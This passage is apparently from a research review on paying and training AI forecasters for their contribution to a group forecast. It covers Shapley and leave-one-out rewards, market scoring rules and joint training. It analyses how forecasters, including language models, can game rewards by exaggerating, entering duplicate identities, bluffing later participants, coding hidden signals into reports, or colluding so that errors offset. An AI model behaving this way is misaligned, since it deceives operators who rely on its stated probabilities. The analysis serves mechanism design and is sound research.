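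Sim and colleagues tested the theory with three contributors and several kinds of Bayesian model, on tasks such as predicting heart disease and the output of a power plant. One contributor tried five manipulations, including withholding half its data, mislabelling some of it and submitting three copies of everything. In each case, it earned the most by being honest. But when the researchers added enough noise to the validation set, it could earn more by withholding data or submitting noisy data, because the resulting models were less confident. The tests covered a fixed list of manipulations, so they don't show how a contributor that searched for profitable ones would behave.

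Practical limits on payment can weaken the guarantee. If the mediator caps rewards, honesty remains a best choice but may not be the only one. In one test with a cap of 0.06, a contributor who tripled their data earned as much as an honest one. If the mediator instead scales rewards to fit a budget, it has to fix the scale in advance, since the proof fails if the scale depends on what contributors submit. A mediator without a validation set can test each contributor's data against part of the others' data, but not against the contributor's own, because the contributor could then submit data chosen to predict itself.

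### Entering twice

The guarantee also depends on the rule that each contributor enters only once. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, two sellers offer identical data and each receives half of the payment. If one of them enters the same data again under another name, the market splits the payment equally among three datasets. That seller now receives 2/3 and the other 1/3, although the prediction is no better. The leave-one-out reward would pay both sellers nothing.

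A participant can raise its Shapley reward by entering copies of itself even when participants' information is not identical. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that one extra copy never lowers a participant's total reward if contributions shrink as groups grow and copies add nothing. In their example, a participant adds 3 when alone, 2 on average when joining one of two others, and 1 when joining both. Its Shapley reward is the average of these, 2. If it enters twice, its total rises to 7/3, because one of two entries is more likely than a single entry to join early, when there is more to add. As it enters more copies, its total approaches 3, the reward it would get if nobody else took part.

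Contributions don't always shrink, though. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, neither person's information is worth anything without the other's. Each person's Shapley reward is half the total, but a person who entered twice would receive only a third between the two entries, because the other person would be more likely to arrive after at least one of the copies and complete the pair.

Copies also change the group forecast when it is a plain average. If one of five forecasters enters twice, its weight rises from 1/5 to 1/3. A forecaster that wants to pull the average towards its belief can therefore enter again instead of exaggerating.

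### Payments that resist copying

Han and colleagues show that the *Banzhaf value* is more robust. It averages a participant's contribution over all groups of the others, weighted equally, so middle-sized groups count most. In their example, the participant's total reward stays at 2 if it enters twice and falls to 1.5 if it enters three times. But Banzhaf rewards don't generally add up to the whole gain.

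They also encourage more exaggeration. Repeating the derivation above with Banzhaf weights gives a multiplier of 2.10 for five forecasters. The table compares four rewards. The second column is for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 and expects the other four in its group to report 0.5. The last two columns use Han and colleagues' example.

| Reward | Best report | Total for entering once | Total for entering twice |
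|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement from own report alone | 0.600 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley | 0.656 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Banzhaf | 0.710 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |

In these examples, the rewards that discourage copying most also encourage the most exaggeration. A large group already contains the other copies of a forecast, so a duplicate adds nothing. But each report also has less influence on a large group's forecast, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

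Agarwal and colleagues instead reduce each Shapley reward according to how similar a seller's data are to everyone else's. In their example with two sellers, a seller who enters twice sees its share of the total fall from 0.18 to 0.09. But even when neither seller copies, each receives only 0.18 instead of 0.5. They prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the whole amount and make copying unprofitable, because an operator who sees three identical entries can't tell whether they come from three sellers or two.

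Applying this penalty to forecasts would give forecasters a new reason to misreport. Two accurate forecasters with separate evidence will often report similar probabilities, and either could reduce its penalty by moving its report away from the other's. A forecaster with several entries could also disguise them by adding a little noise to each.

Changing how the market measures value can also help. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a test with two parties that hold images of handwritten digits. One party enters four extra copies of its data. When the Shapley calculation used the model's accuracy, the copier's combined share grew with each copy and the honest party's share shrank. With the paper's own measure of value, the two parties' shares were equal.

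The simplest protection is to check identities, which Sim and colleagues consider realistic for registered businesses. Another is to require a stake, as in Lambert and colleagues' main design. Payments there depend on how much money is behind each report, so splitting a stake between several names doesn't change the total payment. However, that design rewards forecasters for accuracy rather than for improving the group forecast.

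### The cost of trying every group

An exact Shapley calculation may need a forecast from every possible group. Five forecasters form only 32 groups, counting the empty one, but 30 form more than a billion. Agarwal and colleagues instead average a seller's contribution over randomly chosen orders. By their formula, with 30 sellers, about 22,000 orders per seller are enough for a 95% chance that every share is within 0.05 of its exact value. Sampling needn't weaken incentives, since Sim and colleagues show that their truthfulness result still holds if the estimates are right on average.

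An operator who uses a plain average and the Brier score doesn't need to sample groups. The average score of all groups of a given size depends only on the sum of the reports and the sum of their squares, so the calculation is easy even with hundreds of forecasters. Computation is a greater problem when the operator has to run or retrain a large model for each group, for example if a language model reads the reports and writes the final forecast.

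Substitutes that are faster to compute than Shapley values can change what the reward encourages. In *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing*, Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone (2026) consider Shapley values too slow for real-time payments to networks of weather stations. They instead measure how strongly an AI weather model's forecast depends on each station's data, which requires no knowledge of the actual weather. Station locations chosen with this measure on a European grid captured at least 92% of the value of the best possible choice.

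This Shapley measure rewards stations for influencing the forecast, whether or not they improve it. In simulated attacks, stations could raise their scores by exaggerating how unusual their local weather was. Comparing scores with pre-attack scores could expose the exaggeration, but detection methods without that baseline failed. Stations that submitted their location's long-term average instead of taking measurements escaped detection.

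## What changes if the forecaster sees the group forecast first?

All the contribution rewards so far depend on a group forecast that the operator calculates from everyone's reports. A market scoring rule needs no such calculation because forecasters take turns, and each one sees the current group forecast and replaces it with its own report. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) designed these rules to work like an ordinary proper score when there is one forecaster and like a betting market when there are many.

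The operator posts a starting forecast, r₀. The first forecaster replaces it with r₁, the second replaces that with r₂, and so on. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster who reported r_t receives

S(r_t) − S(r_{t−1}),

which is its own score minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

### Honesty is best for a single move

Suppose the current forecast is q, and a forecaster who has seen it believes p and reports r. The expected Brier loss of any forecast is its squared distance from p plus a term that depends only on p. That term cancels, so the forecaster's expected payment is

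(q − p)² − (r − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when r = p, so honesty is best. The argument works for any strictly proper score.

If the current forecast is 0.5 and the forecaster believes 0.6, an honest report earns 0.01 on average, while a report of 1.0 earns 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15. Exaggerating lowers the average reward because the report itself becomes the group forecast, so the forecaster is scored on exactly the number it reports. Under the leave-one-out reward, 1.0 was the best report for a forecaster with the same belief when four others averaged 0.5.

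The same payment also rewards forecasters for adding information. An honest forecaster expects to earn (q − p)², which is zero if it agrees with the current forecast and grows as its evidence moves it further away. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that a forecaster can always earn zero by changing nothing, so nobody needs to expect a loss from taking part. The operator's total cost is also limited, because the scores of all the forecasts between the first and last cancel out. With a starting forecast of 0.5 and the Brier score, the operator pays at most 0.25, however many forecasters take part.

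The forecasters now have to combine the evidence themselves. In the earlier example, two forecasters have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time. If both signals point to the event, the first forecaster moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second should move it to 0.845. But if the second has only read the same article as the first, its belief is 0.7 and it should leave the forecast unchanged. Counting the article twice and reporting 0.845 would lose it 0.021 on average. The operator doesn't need to know how much evidence the forecasters share, but each forecaster has to judge this for itself. A mistake by the last forecaster carries over in full to the final forecast, whereas averaging the forecasts would reduce its effect.

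Seeing the current forecast also affects how much research is worthwhile. In this example, the first signal lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.040 and the second by only 0.029. If obtaining a signal were worthwhile only for a reduction of at least 0.035, the first forecaster would do the research and the second would not, although both would report honestly.

A single probability can't always pass on what a forecaster knows, as in the earlier example where each forecaster sees one fair coin and the event is that the two match. Conitzer notes that a slight bias in one coin solves this problem. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the first forecaster reports 0.51 when its own coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails. The second forecaster can then work out what the first saw and knows whether the coins match. But the first expects to earn only 0.0001 for its half of the evidence,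 while the second expects to earn 0.2499.

### Bluffing

If the first forecaster can move again, it can do far better by lying. Suppose its coin makes a match 51% likely, but it reports 0.49. The lie lowers its score by 0.0003 on average. A trusting second forecaster then misreads the first coin and moves the forecast to 0 if the coins match, or to 1 if they don't. The first forecaster corrects the mistake and gains 1.

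*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) defines this kind of *bluffing* as betting against one's own information to deceive later participants and profit from their mistakes. A forecaster's last move is always honest, because the proof for a single move applies to it. The smallest case in which bluffing can be profitable has two forecasters, usually called Alice and Bob. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again.

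Bob will be honest because he has only one move, and Alice will be honest on her last one. If she can tell from Bob's report what he knows, her last report will reflect all their evidence, whatever she did at the start. This fixes their combined earnings, so Alice earns most by choosing the first move that leaves Bob the least to earn. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) proves this for any proper score.

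The table gives Alice's expected total under the Brier score in two situations. In the first, she and Bob have the independent 70% signals, and the forecast starts at 0.5. In the second, each sees one fair coin, and they forecast whether both coins land heads. The forecast starts at 0.25, and Alice has tails. Bob assumes that any change Alice makes is honest and that she has no information if she makes no change.

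| Alice's first move | Two 70% signals | Two coins, Alice has tails |
|---|---|---|
| Report her belief | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Leave the forecast unchanged | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| Report as if she had seen the opposite | −0.001 | 0.313 |

Alice does best to be honest at once with the 70% signals, but to lie with the coins. If she has tails, the event can't happen, so an honest report of 0 earns her 0.0625. If she instead reports 0.5, as if she had heads, she loses 0.1875 at first. But half the time Bob has heads and moves the forecast to 1, and she then earns 1 by moving it back to 0.

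A sensible Bob would soon stop trusting Alice. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a version of the coin game that uses the logarithmic score and lets Alice either be honest or pretend to have heads. If the coins are fair, she pretends to have heads in one third of the cases where she has tails. Bob therefore moves the forecast only to 0.75 when she appears to have heads and he has heads too. If Alice is also allowed to make no change, the game with the Brier score has an equilibrium in which she leaves the forecast alone at first and reports her evidence only at the end.

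### When evidence comes out early

The two columns differ because a second signal is worth less than the first, while a second coin is worth more. Knowing one coin lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.0625, and knowing the other as well lowers it by a further 0.125. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) call pieces of evidence *substitutes* if each becomes less valuable as more of the others are known, and *complements* if each becomes more valuable. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when they are close together and it takes both readings to know whether they are.

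If Alice's evidence is a substitute for Bob's, revealing it leaves him less to earn, so she should reveal it at once. If it is a complement, revealing it makes Bob's evidence more valuable, so she should wait. Chen and Waggoner prove that with strict, strong substitutes, all forecasters report honestly as early as they usefully can in every equilibrium. With strict, strong complements, they all wait as long as they can. Both results require that honest reports reveal what the forecasters know.

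"Strong" here means that the value of Bob's evidence must fall even if Alice reveals only part of hers, or a blurred version of it. The theorem needs this condition because forecasters can be vague about their evidence as well as withhold it. If the condition fails, immediate honesty isn't an equilibrium for some order of moves. Chen and Waggoner's results are largely negative on whether an operator can turn any evidence into substitutes by choosing the right score. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) still describes strategic behaviour in prediction markets as "highly complex and not fully understood".

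Chen and colleagues find that immediate honesty is the only equilibrium when signals are conditionally independent and the score is logarithmic, regardless of how many forecasters there are or how often they move. This applies, for example, to customers who each know whether their own copy of a product broke and are forecasting whether the batch was well made.

Signals can also be independent without any such condition, like votes that together decide an election. Immediate honesty is then not an equilibrium if each signal always affects the forecast and anyone moves more than once. If the market has no fixed last move, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of moves. These theorems don't quite cover the coin game, because Bob's coin doesn't matter once Alice has tails, but the table shows the same incentive against immediate honesty.

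New information that arrives during the forecasting period can also make waiting worthwhile. In an example from Ban, an expert receives a measurement on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. Each measurement is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so the average of two different measurements is the exact answer. If the expert reveals the first measurement, there is a 50% chance that Monday's will differ from it and everyone will know the answer. If the expert keeps it secret, there is a 75% chance that the three measurements will not all be the same, in which case only the expert can announce the answer on Tuesday.

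### The choice of score and the correlation of errors

The score matters even when the evidence is favourable. Suppose Alice and Bob have the 70% signals again, but Bob accepts any number from Alice as her real belief. Under the logarithmic score, she still does best by reporting 0.7. Under the Brier score, she would earn 0.052 in total by reporting 0.95, compared with 0.040 for honesty, because Bob would move the forecast too far and she would be rewarded for the large correction. If Bob knew what signals Alice could have, he would see that 0.95 can't be her real belief. But a language model's honest forecast could be almost any number, so such a lie would be harder to recognize.

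Ban finds a similar contrast for forecasts of a quantity, such as a company's earnings, when the forecasters' signals have normally distributed errors. Under the quadratic score, the equivalent of the Brier score for such forecasts, reporting honestly right away is never Alice's best choice. For some correlations between the errors, small lies earn her less than honesty would, but a large enough lie earns her more.

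Under the logarithmic score, honesty depends on the correlation between the forecasters' errors. If nobody has useful prior information and the two signals are equally accurate, Alice is honest at once for any correlation from −0.5 up to, but not including, 1. If her typical error is half of Bob's, the range narrows to between about −0.37 and 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, Bob's signal adds nothing to hers. Above 0.5, his signal helps to estimate her error, so it becomes more useful once her signal is known. Two accurate forecasters who make similar mistakes can therefore have a reason to hide what they know, even though their evidence looks redundant.

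### Making early reports count for more

Discounting can remove the reason to wait. Chen and colleagues propose multiplying each payment by a factor that shrinks with every move. Forecasters with independent signals may still bluff, but their forecast approaches the right probability over time. Ban instead weights each *score* by the time of the report, with later reports weighted less. A forecaster receives its own weighted score minus the weighted score of the previous report. For normally distributed signals, Ban proves that a steep enough discount makes it best to report honestly and immediately, unless the errors are perfectly correlated.

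In the coin game, this works if the score of Alice's first report counts at least twice as much as the score of Bob's. But with such a steep discount, forecasters can get paid without adding information. Ban's method requires scores that are zero or negative, such as the Brier score with a minus sign, so if the weight halves between two reports, a forecaster who repeats a forecast of 0.5 receives 0.125. Ban regards these unearned payments as a minor flaw because the operator's total loss is still limited. Halving the weight also halves what a later forecaster can gain from research.

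Ban also considers paying each forecaster the lowest of the payments for its moves, so that nobody has a reason to move twice. People would still choose when to move, and they could evade the rule by using several identities. An operator of AI models has more control over when each model moves and how many identities it uses.

### Separate copies in random orders

This design for AI forecasters is an inference from these results, not a published mechanism. The operator puts the models in a random order and starts a fresh copy of the first one. The copy sees the question and the starting forecast, does its research, and replaces the forecast with its own. A fresh copy of the next model then does the same with the updated forecast, and so on through the order. Each copy's reward is the change in score that its own forecast produced. The operator repeats this with other random orders and averages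 each model's rewards.

Each copy reports once and can't choose when, so it has no reason to wait or bluff. Reporting its belief is best whatever the earlier copies did, because their reports are already fixed and later copies can't affect its payment. The operator can average the final reports from the different orders into one forecast, but the copies' payments mustn't depend on that average, or the copies would again have a reason to exaggerate.

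The closest precedent is another of Conitzer's mechanisms, in which participants report their information. Each participant earns the improvement from adding their information to what earlier participants reported, and averaging over all possible orders gives the Shapley reward. With the two 70% signals, a model would earn about 0.034 on average, the same as its Shapley reward. Real models may reach different forecasts when the same group goes in a different order, so in practice the rewards would only resemble Shapley rewards.

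The main drawback is the number of queries. A plain average of five models needs five queries. Running all 120 orders of those models would need 600, or 325 if orders that begin the same way share their early steps. Ten models have more than 3.6 million orders, so the operator would have to sample orders. With five models, 20 random orders need 100 queries. The copies within an order must also run one after another, although different orders can run at the same time.

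Calculating a precise credit for a single question takes many queries. Chen and Waggoner use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, to estimate the value of information from samples. For Brier payments, which lie between −1 and 1, the bound requires 2,952 random orders for a 95% chance that a model's average is within 0.05 of its true value. For five models, that is 14,760 queries. This is a worst-case figure, and the incentive doesn't depend on such precision. One random order per question gives each model the right payment on average, and the errors average out over many questions.

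Randomizing the order of the copies doesn't help them share evidence that a probability can't convey. They could leave written notes for later copies, but a copy rewarded only for its own step gains nothing by writing a useful note.

### Why the copies need separate payments

Honesty at every step depends on paying each copy separately. Suppose one model supplies all the copies in an order and receives their combined payment. The total is

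[S(r₁) − S(r₀)] + [S(r₂) − S(r₁)] + … + [S(r_n) − S(r_{n−1})] = S(r_n) − S(r₀).

Every report between the first and last forecasts cancels out of the total reward. If two copies move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.7, and the event happens, they earn 0.09 and 0.07, or 0.16 together. If the first reports 0.01 instead and the second still reports 0.7, they earn −0.73 and 0.89, which again add up to 0.16.

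The last copy still has a reason to be honest, but the others gain only by helping it. To help, they could use their reports as a code, with 0.01 standing for one piece of evidence and 0.02 for another. The final forecast might then be excellent even though the earlier reports did not reflect what those copies believed.

Combining the rewards of two copies of a model is worse when a different model forecasts between them. The copies are then in Alice's position, and the first can mislead the other model so that the second profits from correcting the error. Each model should therefore forecast only once in a sequence, and different models shouldn't share rewards.

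Training can combine the payments by accident. If the algorithm credits every report with the total reward from a whole order, a model that supplies several steps receives the combined reward in the formula above. To preserve the incentive for honesty, the algorithm must credit each report only with the payment for its own step. Choosing between trained versions of a model by their total reward would bring the problem back, because it could favor a version whose early copies set up easy gains for later ones.

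## What happens when models are trained on group performance?

The calculations so far assume a forecaster that knows how its reward works and chooses the best report accordingly. A language model can learn to exaggerate without knowing anything about the reward or reasoning strategically, because the training algorithm samples its reports, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

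### How a reward becomes a reporting habit

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, describe a typical procedure. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer ends in a probability. The questions concern past events whose outcomes the model doesn't know, so the algorithm can score the answers at once. It then calculates the *advantage* of each answer:

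A_i = S(p_i) − the average score of all the sampled answers,

where S(p_i) is the score of answer i. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

On any one question, this pushes the model's reports towards whatever happened. The reports it learns to give depend on the average push over many questions with similar evidence. Suppose the events in these questions happen 60% of the time, and the model samples reports of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows the average advantage of each report under the Brier score. For the leave-one-out reward, the group forecast is a plain average, and four other forecasters all report 0.5.

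| Sampled report | Advantage under the accuracy reward | Advantage under the leave-one-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.005 | −0.0046 |
| 0.6 | +0.015 | −0.0010 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | +0.0018 |
| 0.8 | −0.025 | +0.0038 |

The accuracy reward makes reports of 0.6 more common, while the leave-one-out reward makes reports of 0.8 more common. Once the model often reports 0.8, some of its samples will be higher and earn even more. This continues until the model reports 1.0, which is also the best report under the earlier formula. This can happen without the model seeing the other forecasts or knowing that a group forecast exists, as long as its answers vary enough for the algorithm to compare them.

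When training compares each answer with the average, the part of the leave-one-out reward that the forecaster can't affect cancels out. If the other forecasters' reports are fixed, training a model on this reward therefore has exactly the same effect as training it on the group's score. Experiments that train models on a group's score are thus also evidence about contribution rewards.

Forecasting models have already learned to exaggerate during training, though for a different reason. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained using the Brier score as its reward. When the algorithm divided rewards by their spread, as in the experiment by Bereket and Leskovec, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9%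 were that extreme. In one answer, the model wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". The Brier score does not reward exaggeration, so the exaggeration came from the training algorithm.

### Negative correlation learning

Researchers were training groups of models together long before language models. In 1999, Yong Liu and Xin Yao introduced *negative correlation learning*, which trains several neural networks and encourages them to disagree. As *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) explains, the method adds a term to each network's loss that pushes its output away from the group's average. A setting λ controls how strong the push is. For squared errors, the total loss is

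average error of the members − λ × diversity.

The earlier decomposition showed that the members' average error equals the group's error plus diversity. The loss is therefore also equal to

error of the group + (1 − λ) × diversity.

If λ is 0, each network learns by itself. If λ is 1, only the group's error counts, so the networks' predictions can spread out around their average without raising the loss. If λ is above 1, the networks can keep lowering the loss by moving their predictions further apart, which is why the 2018 paper restricts λ to between 0 and 1.

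Suppose the correct output is 0.7. Two networks that output 0.4 and 1.0 have the right average, and their diversity is 0.09. When λ is 0.5, this spread adds 0.045 to the loss, so training pulls both networks towards 0.7. When λ is 1, the loss is zero, so neither network changes.

### Learner collusion

Setting λ to 1 is known as *joint training*, because it trains the networks only on their combined prediction. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that joint training gave less accurate combined predictions than training each network separately. They compared the two methods on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, using groups of 3 to 10 networks with eight different designs. Separate training was more accurate every time, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, the combined prediction of five networks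 with the ResNet-18 design was right 68.1% of the time after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure to *learner collusion*, in which networks shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. The name suggests a conspiracy, but ordinary training produces the effect. They looked for it in groups of 5 to 20 small networks trained on four datasets, including one of weather data and one of measurements of abalone, a sea snail. They varied the balance between separate and joint training, and three results pointed to collusion:

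- Diversity stayed low for most settings but rose sharply close to full joint training, often to well above the group's squared error.
- Some networks consistently predicted too high and others too low. Correcting for these constant shifts removed about half of the diversity under joint training without changing the group's predictions.
- Removing some of the networks at random greatly increased the group's error after joint training but had little effect otherwise.

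The constant shifts resemble the offsetting lies that theory allows even when the operator combines reports correctly. The other half of the diversity could include shifts that vary from case to case, which are harder to detect.

Jeffares and colleagues argue that joint training rewards networks for appearing diverse, a false diversity that doesn't carry over to new data. In their tests on two other sets of images, the performance gap between training images and new ones was indeed larger after joint training. But the formula above shows that joint training only stops penalizing networks for spreading out and doesn't reward them for it. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain signals, makes a similar objection. Its model learned from a loss calculated on averaged outputs and still worked well on new data. The paper doesn't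 explain why this works when outputs from several trials are averaged but fails for groups of separate networks.

### Language models that learn as a group

In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to training a group of AI forecasters. They made eight slightly different versions of one language model by giving each its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. Each version assigned probabilities to the answers to multiple-choice questions. The group forecast was the plain average of these probabilities, and its loss was minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-4B on the 170,300 training questions.

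| What the training targeted | Loss of the group forecast | Average loss of a single version |
|---|---|---|
| Group score only | 0.261 | 4.366 |
| 90% group score, 10% individual scores | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| Individual scores only | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Training on the group score alone led to individual forecasts that were much worse than guessing. A loss of 4.366 is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 1.3%, while guessing among four answers would give it 25%. The group's loss corresponds to a probability of 77%. With another model, Llama 3.2-3B, all eight versions did worse than guessing, and three gave the same letter for nearly every question in one of the tests.

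Group training also produced the worst group forecast, even on the training questions. A failure to generalize can't explain that, so Lin and colleagues blame the training process. How strongly training corrects each version depends on that version's share of the total probability the group assigns to the right answer. If one version gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.01, the second version's share is about 1%, so training barely corrects it. So a version can stay confidently wrong as long as another version is right.

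The earlier result that equilibrium reports never hurt the group doesn't guarantee the same for trained models, because training can stall long before it reaches an equilibrium. A language model computes its probabilities from internal scores, and training can stall when a probability is close to 0 or 1 because small changes to the scores then barely change it.

Giving individual scores even a small weight helped a great deal. On new questions, the group loss for Llama 3.2-3B was 0.610 with the group score alone and 0.427 when individual scores had a weight of 10%. Doubling the number of versions to 16 raised the loss to 0.960 with the group score alone but lowered it to 0.390 with the 10% weight. Models that were better at the task needed less weight on individual scores. For Qwen3-4B, 1% was enough to bring accuracy close to that of separate training. Lin and colleagues ran each setting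 only once, but the problem with using the group score alone appeared in several models.

All eight versions in this experiment learned at the same time. Training one forecaster while its partners stay fixed might avoid some of these problems. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies negative correlation learning to language models and similarly trains the members one after another, because joint training can collapse.

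### Rewards for the best attempt and the majority vote

Developers also train language models on the combined result of several answers from the same model. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used what amounts to a leave-one-out reward. Each answer's reward was the group's score with that answer minus the group's score without it.

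In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B wrote programs in groups of eight, and a group succeeded if at least one program worked. A program therefore earned credit only if it was the only one in its group that worked. The table compares this method with rewarding each program for its own result. It shows the share of new problems solved with different numbers of attempts.

| Reward used in training | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
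|---|---|---|---|
| Each program's own result | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| Contribution to a group of eight | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |

The group reward made single attempts worse and sets of attempts much better. On the easier problems from another test, the success rate for single attempts fell by only 0.3 percentage points, while success with ten attempts rose from 34.5% to 43.2%.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on group performance can make single attempts worse. The two objectives never conflict on any one problem, because a better chance of writing a working program helps both the individual and the group. But the group objective gives far more weight to hard problems. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets about 61 times as much weight as one it solves 50% of the time. Since the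 same model handles every problem, learning to solve the hard ones can make it worse at the others.

The damage may be reversible. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a model first on group success, then on individual success. On two tests of reasoning about images, the model was right 64.4% of the time with one attempt, compared with 63.7% after individual training alone.

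Averaging probabilities creates a more direct conflict than working with programs, where a wrong answer never helps the group. In the example at the start of this section, 0.6 was the most accurate report but 0.8 helped the group more, so each reward is highest for a different answer to the same question.

Majority voting was less harmful in Tang and colleagues' experiments. They trained a smaller Llama model to do well in votes among four of its answers to mathematics problems. Both the votes and the individual answers seemed to become more accurate during training than with an individual reward. An answer earned credit only if removing it could change the result, which requires the winning answer to lead by exactly one vote. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) also finds that training for a majority vote focuses on questions where the vote is close. By contrast, every report affects a plain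 average of probabilities, so a contribution reward can encourage exaggeration on every question.

Some methods reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, so they don't require knowing the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward of this kind eventually makes the model always give its most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that such training changes individual answers more than the majority vote. Accuracy rose by 17 to 19 percentage points for single answers and for votes among four answers, but by 8 points for votes among 64. For forecasters, this reward would reduce disagreement, whereas a contribution reward under a plain average would exaggerate it.

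Researchers have also used Shapley rewards to train language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of agents that use tools to solve complex problems. It combines a shared reward for accuracy with Shapley-based credit for each agent and a reward for using tools well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that a shared reward alone doesn't deal with free-riding. The agents solve problems rather than make forecasts, so these results don't show how Shapley rewards affect stated probabilities.

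### How developers train AI forecasters now

The main published methods for training language-model forecasters reward each forecast for its own accuracy. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026), by Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison, describes how their company, Mantic, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with the Brier score as the reward. The model's score on the Metaculus questions described earlier rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models.

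In Aitchison and colleagues' tests, the trained model was also harder to replace than any other team member except Grok 4. Mantic had collected the background material for every question before training, so the model couldn't have learned to look for different evidence. It must have learned to interpret the evidence differently from other models, although its reward didn't encourage it to disagree with them.

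The gain in accuracy may be somewhat inflated. The training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions resolved between May and July 2025, so the training outcomes may have taught the model something about the test period. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their model only on forecasts made after every training question had resolved. They used no group reward, and combining seven of the model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket.

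Another model, OpenForecaster, answers open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, and states how confident it is. When it was trained with a Brier reward alone, 40% of its answers were "Unknown", stated with almost no confidence. The low confidence was appropriate, so these answers were honest, but they were useless. Its developers added a reward for correct answers. This reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't give the model a reason to misstate it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that models of this kind, with 8 billion parameters, can match general models with more than 120 billion.

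Rewards with the same best report can still produce different forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with five strictly proper scores, using the same 7,076 questions and number of training steps for each. Calibration error on other questions was 0.110 before training. It fell to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, but only to 0.095 with a score that concentrates on probabilities near one half. There was one training run for each score, but the results suggest that training may end while a model is still some way from the theoretically best report. A model trained on a contribution reward might therefore exaggerate less than the formula predicts.

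Other recent work also focuses on individual performance. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest came closer to market probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards forecasts that a model makes on several dates before an event and shows that the reward is proper. Auzina and colleagues (2026) use a reward based on how a model's belief changes as it works. This reward resembles the payment in a market scoring rule, but it is for a single model's progress.

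No published study appears to have trained language-model forecasters on their contribution to a group forecast. Aitchison and colleagues call for systems that optimize quality and diversity, but they assembled their own team from existing models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey, discusses training forecasters and combining forecasts as separate topics.

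### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could begin with invented events whose probabilities they know. Suppose each event has even odds, and five copies of a language model each read a different note about it. Each note is independently right 70% of the time. A copy whose note points to the event should believe 0.70. The researchers would train separate groups of copies with different rewards and compare their reports with these predictions from the earlier sections:

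| Reward | How the operator combines reports | Predicted report when the belief is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Plain average | 0.70 |
| Shapley | Plain average | 0.79 |
| Leave-one-out | Plain average | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out | Multiplying odds | 0.70, if the others are honest |

Researchers should first train one of the five copies while the other four give fixed, honest reports, and then train all five together. If problems appear only when all five are trained, the cause is more likely to be joint training, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, than the incentive to exaggerate. The copies trained together should have separate weights, because otherwise they couldn't learn errors that offset each other.

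The next step would be to use real questions and give every version of a model the same documents. The researchers wouldn't know the correct probabilities, but they could compare the reports of versions trained with different rewards without waiting for the events to resolve. If the accuracy-trained version reports 0.60 on questions where the other forecasters average about 0.50, the version trained on the leave-one-out reward should report close to 1.00.

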